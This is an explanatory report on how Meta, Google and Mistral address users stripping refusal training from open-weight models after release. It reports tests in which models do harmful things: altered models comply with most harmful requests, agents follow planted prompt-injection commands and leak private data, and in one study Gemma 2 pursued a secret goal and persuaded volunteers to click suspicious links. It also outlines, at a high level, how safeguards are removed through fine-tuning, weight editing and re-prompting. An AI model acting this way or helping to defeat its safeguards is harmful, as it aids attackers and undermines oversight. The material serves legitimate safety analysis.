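# What developers of open-weight AI models say about the removal of safeguards after release

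## Open weights and the safeguards that can be removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish open-weight language models. Before release, they usually train a model to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Anyone who downloads the parameters can undo that training, and the developer cannot restore it. Developers take different positions on this in their safety frameworks, customer guides and model cards, which are documents that describe a model's training, tests and limits. Several of those positions changed in 2025 and 2026.

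### What weights are and what releasing them allows

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts them. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Most releases of weights leave out the training data and training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source".

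Many people instead use AI models that run on a company's servers, either by typing into a chat application or through software that sends requests to a programming interface. The company can see each request, and it can block one, close an account, change the model or withdraw it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The company still keeps the weights and can screen what the customer submits.

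*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and its inability to monitor use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but can never take them back once it has.

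In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

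The same openness makes these models useful. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own machines without sending data to a foreign company. Researchers can study a model's internals, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt the model to it. Users also get a model that no provider can change or discontinue. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release for models too weak to be dangerous.

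It is now less clear that open models are weak enough for that argument to hold. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Two adversaries

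A safeguard can work well against one attacker and do nothing against another. A hostile user of a hosted service can only send messages to the model, while the deployer runs it, controls the system around it, and can ban the user. An attacker who holds the weights runs the model themselves, so nobody else sees the requests, and they can change anything in the file.

A company that keeps its weights private faces only hostile users, unless someone steals the weights. A company that publishes its weights also faces people who can use them to remove the model's safeguards. It still faces hostile users because honest businesses build services on open-weight models, and those services attract them.

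The weights of a very large model are of little use without expensive hardware and the skill to run it, so Tse and colleagues expect that, at the frontier, mainly well-resourced actors will be able to exploit safeguard removal. There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. The first is that one person can alter a model and share the result with thousands who could not have done it themselves. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one removal tool says people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The second reason, from *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse, is that someone with the means could host an altered frontier model in a permissive jurisdiction and sell access to it. The customers would then need neither hardware nor skill.

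### Four kinds of safeguard

The earliest safeguard developers can choose is to leave documents that contain dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A hostile user then cannot extract that knowledge, and a hostile holder of the weights cannot switch the safeguard off but has to supply the missing material, for instance by further training. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out whole areas of science can protect more durably than filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, but they warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

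Refusal training follows the main training and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Hostile users try to get round it with misleading or elaborate wording, and sometimes succeed. Anyone who holds the weights can undo it altogether, either with a modest amount of further training or by editing the weights directly. UK AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with that access. In its own tests of open-weight models on hacking tasks, the institute hardly needed to undo it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

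System-level safeguards run around the model. They include account checks, usage monitors and filters that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The deployer controls them, and they are the main defence against hostile users. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran closed American models with these safeguards off to see the most the models could do, while the public versions kept them on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without system-level safeguards. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says filters are still worth shipping with a model because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give honest developers something to build into their products.

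Licence terms come with the download and may forbid certain uses, but nothing in the file enforces them. Someone who wants to misuse the model can ignore them with little fear of discovery since, as Tse and colleagues point out, the developer cannot observe how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. A licence has more force over an identifiable company that wants to sell a product. Such a company can also hold its own users to terms of service and close the accounts of those who break them.

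### How much removal changes

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measured what a model can do for an attacker before and after its safeguards are removed (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They tested two 2024 model families, Meta's Llama 3 (1B to 405B parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B).

An ideal test would put real weapons questions to each model and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous, so they combined two substitutes. The first is accuracy on a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide what it knew. The second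 is compliance, the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. For biology there were 283 such requests, and another language model judged the replies. The product of the two figures is the model's "effective dangerous capability":

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the increase in the product of a model's accuracy and its rate of compliance with harmful requests when its safeguards are removed. Llama-3.1-405B answered 85% of the biology questions correctly. With its safeguards intact, it complied with 3% of the harmful biology requests, so the product was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of harmful examples, it complied with 80% and its accuracy did not change. The product rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, a gap of 0.65. The table shows the same calculation for the biology results that Dombrowski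 and colleagues report for the Llama family.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.65 |

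Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The trend is real but uneven. The 70B model has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it already complied with 18% of the requests before anyone altered it. This effect is much stronger among the Qwen models. The smallest complied with 74% of harmful biology requests as released, so there was hardly any safeguard to remove, and the same fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.23. The 72B model complied with only 21% at first and ended with a gap of about 0.60. Part of the widening in the Qwen family therefore comes from better refusals in the larger original models. The figure after safeguards are removed is more useful for judging danger, and in the Llama family it rises with each increase in model size.

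Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy. Refusal training had changed how the models responded to dangerous requests but left the underlying knowledge in place, so testing a model with its safeguards intact reveals little about what a hostile person with the weights could get from it. A business can also weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it adapts the model for an ordinary purpose. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset that contained only safe responses, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from zero to 74% or more.

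Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is rough. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse when somebody asks for working instructions, so the measure can overstate the danger. Guessing among four options would earn about 0.25, which inflates the weakest models' scores most. Removing safeguards can also make a model less accurate. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, although the loss was smaller in larger models and the study's other removal method caused almost none.

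Newer work shows that safeguards can still be removed from more recent models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8B parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series. They scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1 and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test. The worst attack pushed every model above 0.74. In early trials, a 32B and a 70B model scored at least as high as most of the smaller ones. Because these scores rate single replies rather than multiplying accuracy by compliance, they neither confirm nor contradict that the gap grows with model size.

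Five of the 21 models had been specially trained to make their refusals hard to remove. For four of them, the training gave little or no protection against deliberate attack. It lowered the fifth model's worst-case score by 0.12, but few people would want to use that model, because it scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the same model without the defence.

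There is little public evidence about removing safeguards from the largest current models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, put harmful requests to 27 models. Two were altered versions without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The article cites a successful removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that the process is uncertain at that scale and can damage the model. Nobody has published a comparable test of the newest frontier releases.

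### Four questions for each developer

The first question is whether a developer acknowledges that its safeguards can be removed. A model card may report only how often the intact model refuses requests. That figure is useful to a deployer worried about hostile users, but it doesn't measure the risk from someone who has the weights and removes the safeguards to do harm.

Developers can test for the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning a model as an attacker would and then measuring the worst it can do. UK AISI considers this a crucial step before an open-weight release. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done it.

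A developer can try to prevent the removal of safeguards, or at least make it less rewarding, by filtering the training data or attempting tamper-resistant training of the kind that did poorly in Hossain and colleagues' tests. It can also choose not to release the weights of a dangerous model.

Responsibility for an altered model could fall on the original developer, the person who made the change or the business that runs the result. Bengio and colleagues describe the question of who should answer for harmful modifications as unsettled, so each developer can give its own answer in its licence and guidance.

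## Meta's guidance: safety belongs to the deployed system

Since 2023 Meta has given much the same advice to companies that build on its open-weight models. The model comes with some safety training, but a safe product also needs filters, tests and other protections around the model, which the company building the product has to supply. Meta repeated this advice in its August 2026 model card for Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model for personal computers.

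### The Llama guides, 2023 to 2025

Meta's earlier guides cover the Llama 2, 3 and 4 models and are now mainly of historical interest. Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model, says that Meta had tested it only in English and could not have covered every situation. It tells developers to run safety tests and tune the chat model for their own application before deploying it.

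Meta released its first guide, the *Responsible Use Guide*, with Llama 2. In it, Meta argued that collaboration would make models better and safer, and that otherwise safety work would depend on a few large companies. The licence prohibited some illegal and harmful uses, but Meta also expected developers to play a "critical role" in making sure new products were responsible.

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* for Llama 3, from April 2024, advised developers to start by deciding what the product is for, writing a policy on what content it may produce, and considering how much helpfulness to give up for caution. They would then adjust the model itself, with further training and evaluation.

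Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* for Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, distinguished protections inside the model from those around it. Meta had built the first kind into the weights and offered tools that developers could add for the second. Llama 3.1 supported eight languages, and the guide made developers who fine-tuned it for another language responsible for ensuring that people could use it safely in that language. The September 2024 edition, for Llama 3.2, advised developers to consider the jurisdiction where they would deploy a product when deciding which practices to adopt.

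By the time of Llama 4, in 2025, Meta had renamed its *Responsible Use Guide* the Developer Use Guide, though the guide's web page kept the old name. The page announced new advice on agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. Meta also released an updated version of its filter model, Llama Guard. According to *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, a summary of the Llama 4 model card by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the model is not designed for standalone deployment and developers should add Meta's safety tools.

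On its *Llama Protections* page, Meta recommended checking and filtering all model inputs and outputs. It encouraged developers to combine its tools with other guardrails, since no single one prevents every risk. For testing, it referred them to public collections of benchmarks, including one for computer security.

The Developer Use Guide remains on Meta's site. The menu on *Muse Spark 1.3*, a Meta product page for developers, links to it under "Safety" and lists Glimmer among the newer models.

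### What Meta does for Muse Glimmer

Meta released Glimmer on August 10, 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta compressed it to run on one consumer graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of memory. It can write code, use other programs and handle private documents on the user's computer without sending anything to a company's servers.

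In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, Meta strongly recommends deploying Glimmer "not as an endpoint in itself" but within a larger system, with whatever further guardrails the use requires. Meta also warns that testing "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios", repeating the 2023 warning almost word for word.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026), the technical report released in October, describes Meta's part of the work, which begins with training. The team trained Glimmer largely to imitate Muse Spark, a larger Meta model. For safety, they first fine-tuned it on examples of correct behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. Muse Spark generated the examples of agent behaviour by working in simulated mailboxes, calendars and other applications. The team discarded examples in which the agent followed a hostile instruction,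 refused a legitimate task or failed to finish a harmless one.

They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties for its behaviour. They rewarded Glimmer for helping with legitimate requests and penalised it for breaking Meta's policies or carrying out actions that an attacker had planted.

Such planted instructions are called prompt injection. An attacker might hide a command in an email so that an agent reading the message forwards private files. Safety training in the weights can help protect the owner from this attacker, who cannot change the model, but it offers much less protection when the owner is the attacker.

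The team also describes filtering Glimmer's initial training data for quality, duplicates and overlap with test questions, but the main text doesn't mention any attempt to leave out dangerous knowledge.

After training, Meta tested Glimmer in four areas: harmful content, risky actions by agents, privacy, and the most severe dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta wrote hostile prompts and tested them on Glimmer with filters on both prompts and answers. The card does not name the filters. These tests are useful to a company building a similar product, but they don't show how Glimmer behaves when someone runs it without filters.

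Two other results give deployers good reason to follow Meta's advice. In Siren AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, 28.4% of attacks on Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. In CIMemories, a test of whether a model shares private information where it doesn't belong, Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. Glimmer's safety training was intact in both tests, so a business that gave the model access to its email or bank account would need further protections even if all its users were honest.

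### What Meta leaves to the deployer

In the card, Meta recommends that deployers write test sets for their own use, run their own safety tests and tune the model for their application and language. For agents that can act in the real world, it suggests having a person confirm any action that cannot be undone. Meta does not intend Glimmer for people under 18. A deployer who builds it into a system that children may use is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

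Deployers also have to find their own filter. Meta's list of released files for Glimmer includes the full weights, two compressed versions, the part that processes images and a small companion model that speeds up answers, but no filter model. Llama Guard is available separately. The technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, mentions "a lightweight inference-time safety mechanism", a protection that works while the model runs, but the main text does not explain what it is.

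### The case for leaving it to the deployer

When Meta publishes a model, it cannot know what people will use each copy for. A poison-control service needs a model that will discuss lethal doses, while a homework helper for children does not. A model trained to be cautious enough for children might refuse to answer the poison-control service in an emergency, and one trained for that service would need stricter controls in the homework helper. The deployer knows who the users are and can choose the right balance between help and caution.

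The deployer also knows what the model is connected to. Meta can train an agent to ask before deleting files, but Meta can't know whether a particular copy has access to a folder of drafts or a company's accounts. The deployer can limit that access, log the agent's actions and require approval for the dangerous ones, and these protections still work when the model makes a mistake.

Companies with closed models also rely on protections around the model, and Meta takes a similar view of its own hosted products. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses the risk of Muse Spark as deployed in Meta AI, the company's chat service. With an open-weight model, Meta does the training and another company does the rest of the work that Meta would do for a hosted product.

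Meta's argument also depends on the benefits of openness. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model for flaws and build better protections. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure how easily Llama's refusals could be removed because Meta had published the weights. This is an advantage, though Meta can fix a flaw only in later versions.

*Responsible Use*, a commentary from the US think tank New America, cites two other reasons Meta gave for releasing Llama 2: small organisations cannot afford to train such models, and repeated training would add to carbon emissions. By Meta's estimates, training Llama 2 used about as much electricity as 70 homes use in a year.

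Together these arguments make a good case for asking deployers to add protections, but they do not show that a model is safe to release to people who will add none. Meta has to judge that by what the model can do on its own.

### How Meta judged Glimmer's risk

Meta's safety framework applies to what the company defines as "Frontier AI". According to the card, Glimmer falls outside the definition because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated the risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems.

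Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of the first version of Muse Spark, which had received "moderate or lower" in both areas. Because Glimmer is broadly weaker, Meta concluded that its risk could be no higher. The card reports no hacking test of Glimmer itself, although Meta built the model for coding and tool use.

The inference is reasonable if Muse Spark's rating reflected what the model could do, but weaker if the rating depended on protections that Meta applies only on its own servers. Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, about a version that reasons for longer, says that tests of both versions without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. Meta's safeguards brought the rating down to "moderate or lower". That finding named only chemistry and biology, which suggests that the cyber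 rating did not depend on safeguards in the same way. The Glimmer card does not discuss this.

Meta tested Glimmer directly on chemistry and biology, where an inference from Muse Spark would have been much less convincing. It compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger Chinese one. The tests cover scientific knowledge and the ability to find faults in laboratory work.

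| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

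Glimmer scored below Gemma on four of the six tests and above both models of its size on the other two. It scored below Kimi K3 on all six, by margins from 1.7 percentage points on laboratory procedures to 17.4 on molecular biology. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". It also ran tests on the obstacles that would stop or slow a real attacker, and again arrived at "moderate or lower". The card gives no scores for those tests.

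The table supports the claim that Glimmer adds little risk, because someone who wanted help with biology could already download Gemma, which did better on most of the tests. It does not show that Gemma or Qwen is safe. If every developer compares its next model with those already available, overall risk can keep rising without any single release appearing to add much.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is less reassuring than the scores make it seem. Far more people can run Glimmer, which needs only one consumer graphics card. Small models have also improved quickly. Glimmer scored 86.5% on the WMDP biology questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than ten times as many parameters, scored 85%, although the two teams may have graded the answers differently.

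### Whether Meta tested an altered version

Neither the card nor the main text of *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports a test of Glimmer with its refusals removed, such as a measure of how many harmful requests it answers after someone fine-tunes it to comply. Meta did compare the compressed versions with the original on 15 general benchmarks and found average losses of 0.2% and 1.0%.

The chemistry and biology scores partly make up for this. They measure what the model knows, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals barely changed this in the models they tested. If Glimmer answered Meta's questions without refusing, its scores should be close to those of a version with its refusals removed. Meta does not say in the card whether any refusals lowered the scores.

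Besides removing refusals, an attacker could fine-tune Glimmer on specialist material to give it knowledge it lacked when Meta tested it. The published scores don't cover that risk. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Meta could run the hostile fine-tuning test that UK AISI recommends at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

### Users who do not want safeguards

Meta's advice works when the deployer wants a safe product. A person who wants help with an attack has no reason to add a filter, write safety tests or ask someone else to approve the model's actions.

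Meta designed Glimmer for people to run at home, where one person is often both deployer and user, so there may be no company between the model and its user. The commands in the card for starting Glimmer load the model, with optional image processing and the companion model for speed, but no filter. An owner who follows them ends up running the model on its own, which Meta advises against later in the card.

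Meta also offers the full weights for fine-tuning, so honest users can weaken the safeguards by accident, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B. A deployer following Meta's advice to test the model for each application would catch this if they tested again after fine-tuning. The card does not mention this risk.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The Glimmer card refers to a usage policy but does not itself mention removal. Meta released that model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify the model.

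Two months after Glimmer, Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the much larger model additional safety training because the weights would be open. That training is also in the weights, where an attacker can try to remove it.

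## Google and Mistral: advice and tools for deployers

Google gives deployers much the same advice as Meta and publishes free tools to help them follow it. In 2024 it admitted that it could not stop people from fine-tuning its open-weight models for harm. By contrast, the French company Mistral released a chat model in 2023 without any moderation and left deployers to decide whether to add it.

### What Google has acknowledged

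In February 2024, Google released the first version of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, with up to 7 billion parameters. In the technical report on that version, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), Google wrote that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". Gemma's terms of use prohibited such fine-tuning, but Google accepted that stronger protections would need more research.

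Google treated the model's own mistakes as a separate problem. An honest developer's product might still produce toxic language or leak personal information. Google could reduce that risk with filters on a hosted service, but Gemma came without them, so Google filtered the training data, tested the model for harmful behaviour and published advice for developers. These measures make the released model safer for ordinary users, but they don't stop someone from retraining it.

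In the same report, Google said it emphasized safety because of the "irreversible nature of this release". It added that nobody had yet clearly defined the harms from open models or established a way to evaluate them. Google said that as models became more capable, it might test them for longer, release them in stages or offer other forms of access.

Google repeated the point about irreversibility in *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) and again in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), where it wrote that releasing weights "requires rigorous risk assessment" for this reason. The safety section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, July 2026) mentions neither irreversibility nor malicious fine-tuning, only a general "risk of malicious uses". This is not evidence that Google changed its mind, because in its safety framework, updated three months earlier, it still warned that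 releasing weights may allow people to remove safeguards.

### What Google tested before release

In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a blog post for Gemma's first release, Google wrote that it held Gemma to a higher bar than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because open models have fewer protections. The evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, computer security, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

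The *Gemma 2* report describes how Google tested the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, on hacking challenges in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. It solved 34 of 76 challenges in the easiest set, compared with 12 for an earlier 7B Gemma coding model and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's closed model. It solved one of 13 in Google's own set and none of the 13 based on Hack the Box, a hacking training site.

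Google also tested whether Gemma 2 could set up copies of AI agents on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. The model completed none of the ten challenges, although it managed 22 of 45 intermediate steps. In a persuasion study, the model chatted with volunteers while pursuing a secret goal. It persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code. Google did not consider these rates significantly different from those of the Gemini models. Based on multiple-choice questions, Google rated the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as low.

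These results are for the instruction-tuned model, which has had safety training. Like Meta's scores for Glimmer, they don't show what the model could do after an attacker trained it further, for instance on examples of successful hacking.

Google ran fewer tests for Gemma 3, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a stronger model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. It reserved deeper tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. It still tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the model had improved at science and mathematics. Google again rated that knowledge as low, but the safety section gives no scores.

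Like Meta's inference from Muse Spark to Glimmer, this one holds only if the stronger model's rating reflects its capabilities rather than the protections on the company's own servers. Google doesn't name the stronger model in the safety section of the Gemma 3 report, so readers can't check which kind of rating it used.

In 2024, Google claimed a higher bar for Gemma, but it later wrote that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The later standard may still be stricter in practice if Google's evaluations of Gemini have become more demanding, but the report does not contain enough detail to tell.

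Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, so its results are more relevant to someone who runs the model alone than Meta's tests of Glimmer, which used a chatbot with filters. Google found "minimal policy violations" at every model size, for both text and image prompts. The policies cover child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google's report includes no violation rates, and its safety section has no results for weapons knowledge or hacking.

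Turning off the filters leaves the refusal training in place. Like UK AISI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of open-weight models to analyse the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Google describes no such test in the safety sections of the four Gemma reports or in the evaluation section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card.

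An attacker may not need to remove Gemma's refusals, because Google also publishes each model in its pretrained form, before instruction tuning and the safety training that comes with it. A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, but anyone can fine-tune it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse. Google said in 2024 that it released these versions to encourage research on safety and on how models work internally.

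### What Gemma knows

Filtering the training data could limit what an attacker gets from either form. In the Gemma 3 report, Google describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. For Gemma 4, Google filtered the data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and, according to the model card, removed child sexual abuse material and some personal information. Google does not say in these passages whether it removed technical material that could help someone make a weapon.

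Meta's comparison with Glimmer provides some outside evidence about Google's filtering. Gemma 4 31B answered most of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so whatever Google filtered out, the model kept or could work out most of the knowledge the test covers.

Google's low rating for Gemma 3 is also a poor guide to Gemma 4, which is much more capable. The table gives some of Google's published scores for the largest Gemma 3 model and the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models.

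| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% |

Part of the increase comes from a thinking mode, absent in Gemma 3, that lets Gemma 4 reason at length before it answers. A model that answers twice as many hard science questions needs a new assessment of its knowledge of weapons, even though none of these tests measures danger directly.

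### Google's case for releasing Gemma

Like Meta, Google argues that open models spread the benefits of AI to small developers and researchers. In its 2024 blog post, Google added that many existing safety tools are designed for cases where a company controls access to the model and can filter requests. People developing protections for open models therefore need open models to work on.

In its reports on the first three versions of Gemma, Google also argued that releasing the model would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more capable systems were already available. Meta's comparison of Glimmer with existing models supports a similar argument.

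As with Glimmer and Kimi K3, the comparison is less reassuring when the better model is much harder to run. In June 2026, GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, ranked above Gemma 4 31B on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, but it takes far more hardware to run. Google's compressed version of Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 GB of memory for text, and the compressed E2B needs less than 1 GB, so it can run on a phone. Google says E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, its largest open model in early 2025.

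In the safety section of the Gemma 4 report, Google says it shares models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It does not explain there how it weighed them for this release, nor does it repeat the "negligible effect" argument.

In the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, Google also wrote that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence of safety because, although Google says it monitors use of its open models and may well find altered versions that people post publicly, it cannot see private use.

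### How Google's safety framework treats open weights

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) sets out how Google handles models that could contribute to severe harm. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of such harm. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another high-impact cyberattacks. The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

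In the framework, Google warns that once people outside the company have a model's weights, they may be able to remove every safeguard, whether Google trained it into the model or ran it alongside. For this reason, Google says the weights should be protected from theft when a model reaches a critical level. For weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, it recommends security strong enough to address insider threats and well-resourced groups outside government.

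A model that reaches a critical level for misuse has to meet two conditions before Google releases it:

1. Google's safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
2. The weights have the recommended security, or Google judges their security adequate for another reason, or it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Google has an exception that lets it publish weights it would otherwise protect, but it has no separate procedure for open-weight models. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contained the same exception and nearly the same warning about the removal of safeguards.

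The exception affects only the second condition. An open-weight model would still have to meet the first, which is hard to do with the safeguards Google lists. Google cannot monitor people who run the model privately, close their accounts or check their identities, and those people can undo the safety training. Google says its assessment may consider how likely people are to deactivate its safeguards, and they are very likely to do so with an open-weight model.

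Google may also consider whether similarly capable models with weaker protections are already public. If they are, its own release would add little risk. The decision to release a dangerous open-weight model would probably depend heavily on this comparison. Google would then have to rely on the "negligible effect" argument, made for the early Gemma models, to justify releasing a model that can help with severe harm.

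Google defends this flexibility by arguing that protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. It reasons that if another company has already published an equally dangerous model, keeping Google's version closed hinders innovation and protects few people. But the framework gives no method for weighing the benefits of open release against the risks, and it does not require testing a model with malicious fine-tuning before such a release. Google says it gives models extra tools and computing power during tests, along with unspecified "other augmentations", which could include fine-tuning.

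The same exception covers models that could automate AI research. At the highest of these levels, Google recommends exceptional security and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence. The rule would allow Google to publish such a model, though nothing in the framework suggests that it plans to.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Gemma. Google defines frontier models as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", and says it may assess other models too. It says in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that it upheld the framework's commitments. The safety section on Gemma 4 cites the 2024 framework but does not state whether the model came close to any of the levels.

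### What Google gives deployers

Google acknowledged in the *Gemma 2* report that, because the models are open, responsibility for safety "also relies on downstream developers". Its main help for them is the *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, a free collection of guides and software that it launched with the first Gemma. In an early version, Peran, Meier-Hellstern and colleagues advised developers to consider problems in both the model and the application. In October 2024 Google extended the toolkit to work with any language model (Mullins, *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, 2024).

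The toolkit follows the order in which a company might build a product. Developers first decide what content the application may produce and how to explain its limits to users. The next guides cover writing safer instructions for the model and fine-tuning it to follow the company's policies. Developers can then compare models or versions side by side and test them against hostile prompts. Finally, they can add protections around the model, including Google's ShieldGemma filter models and SynthID Text, which puts a hidden statistical mark in generated text that others can detect.

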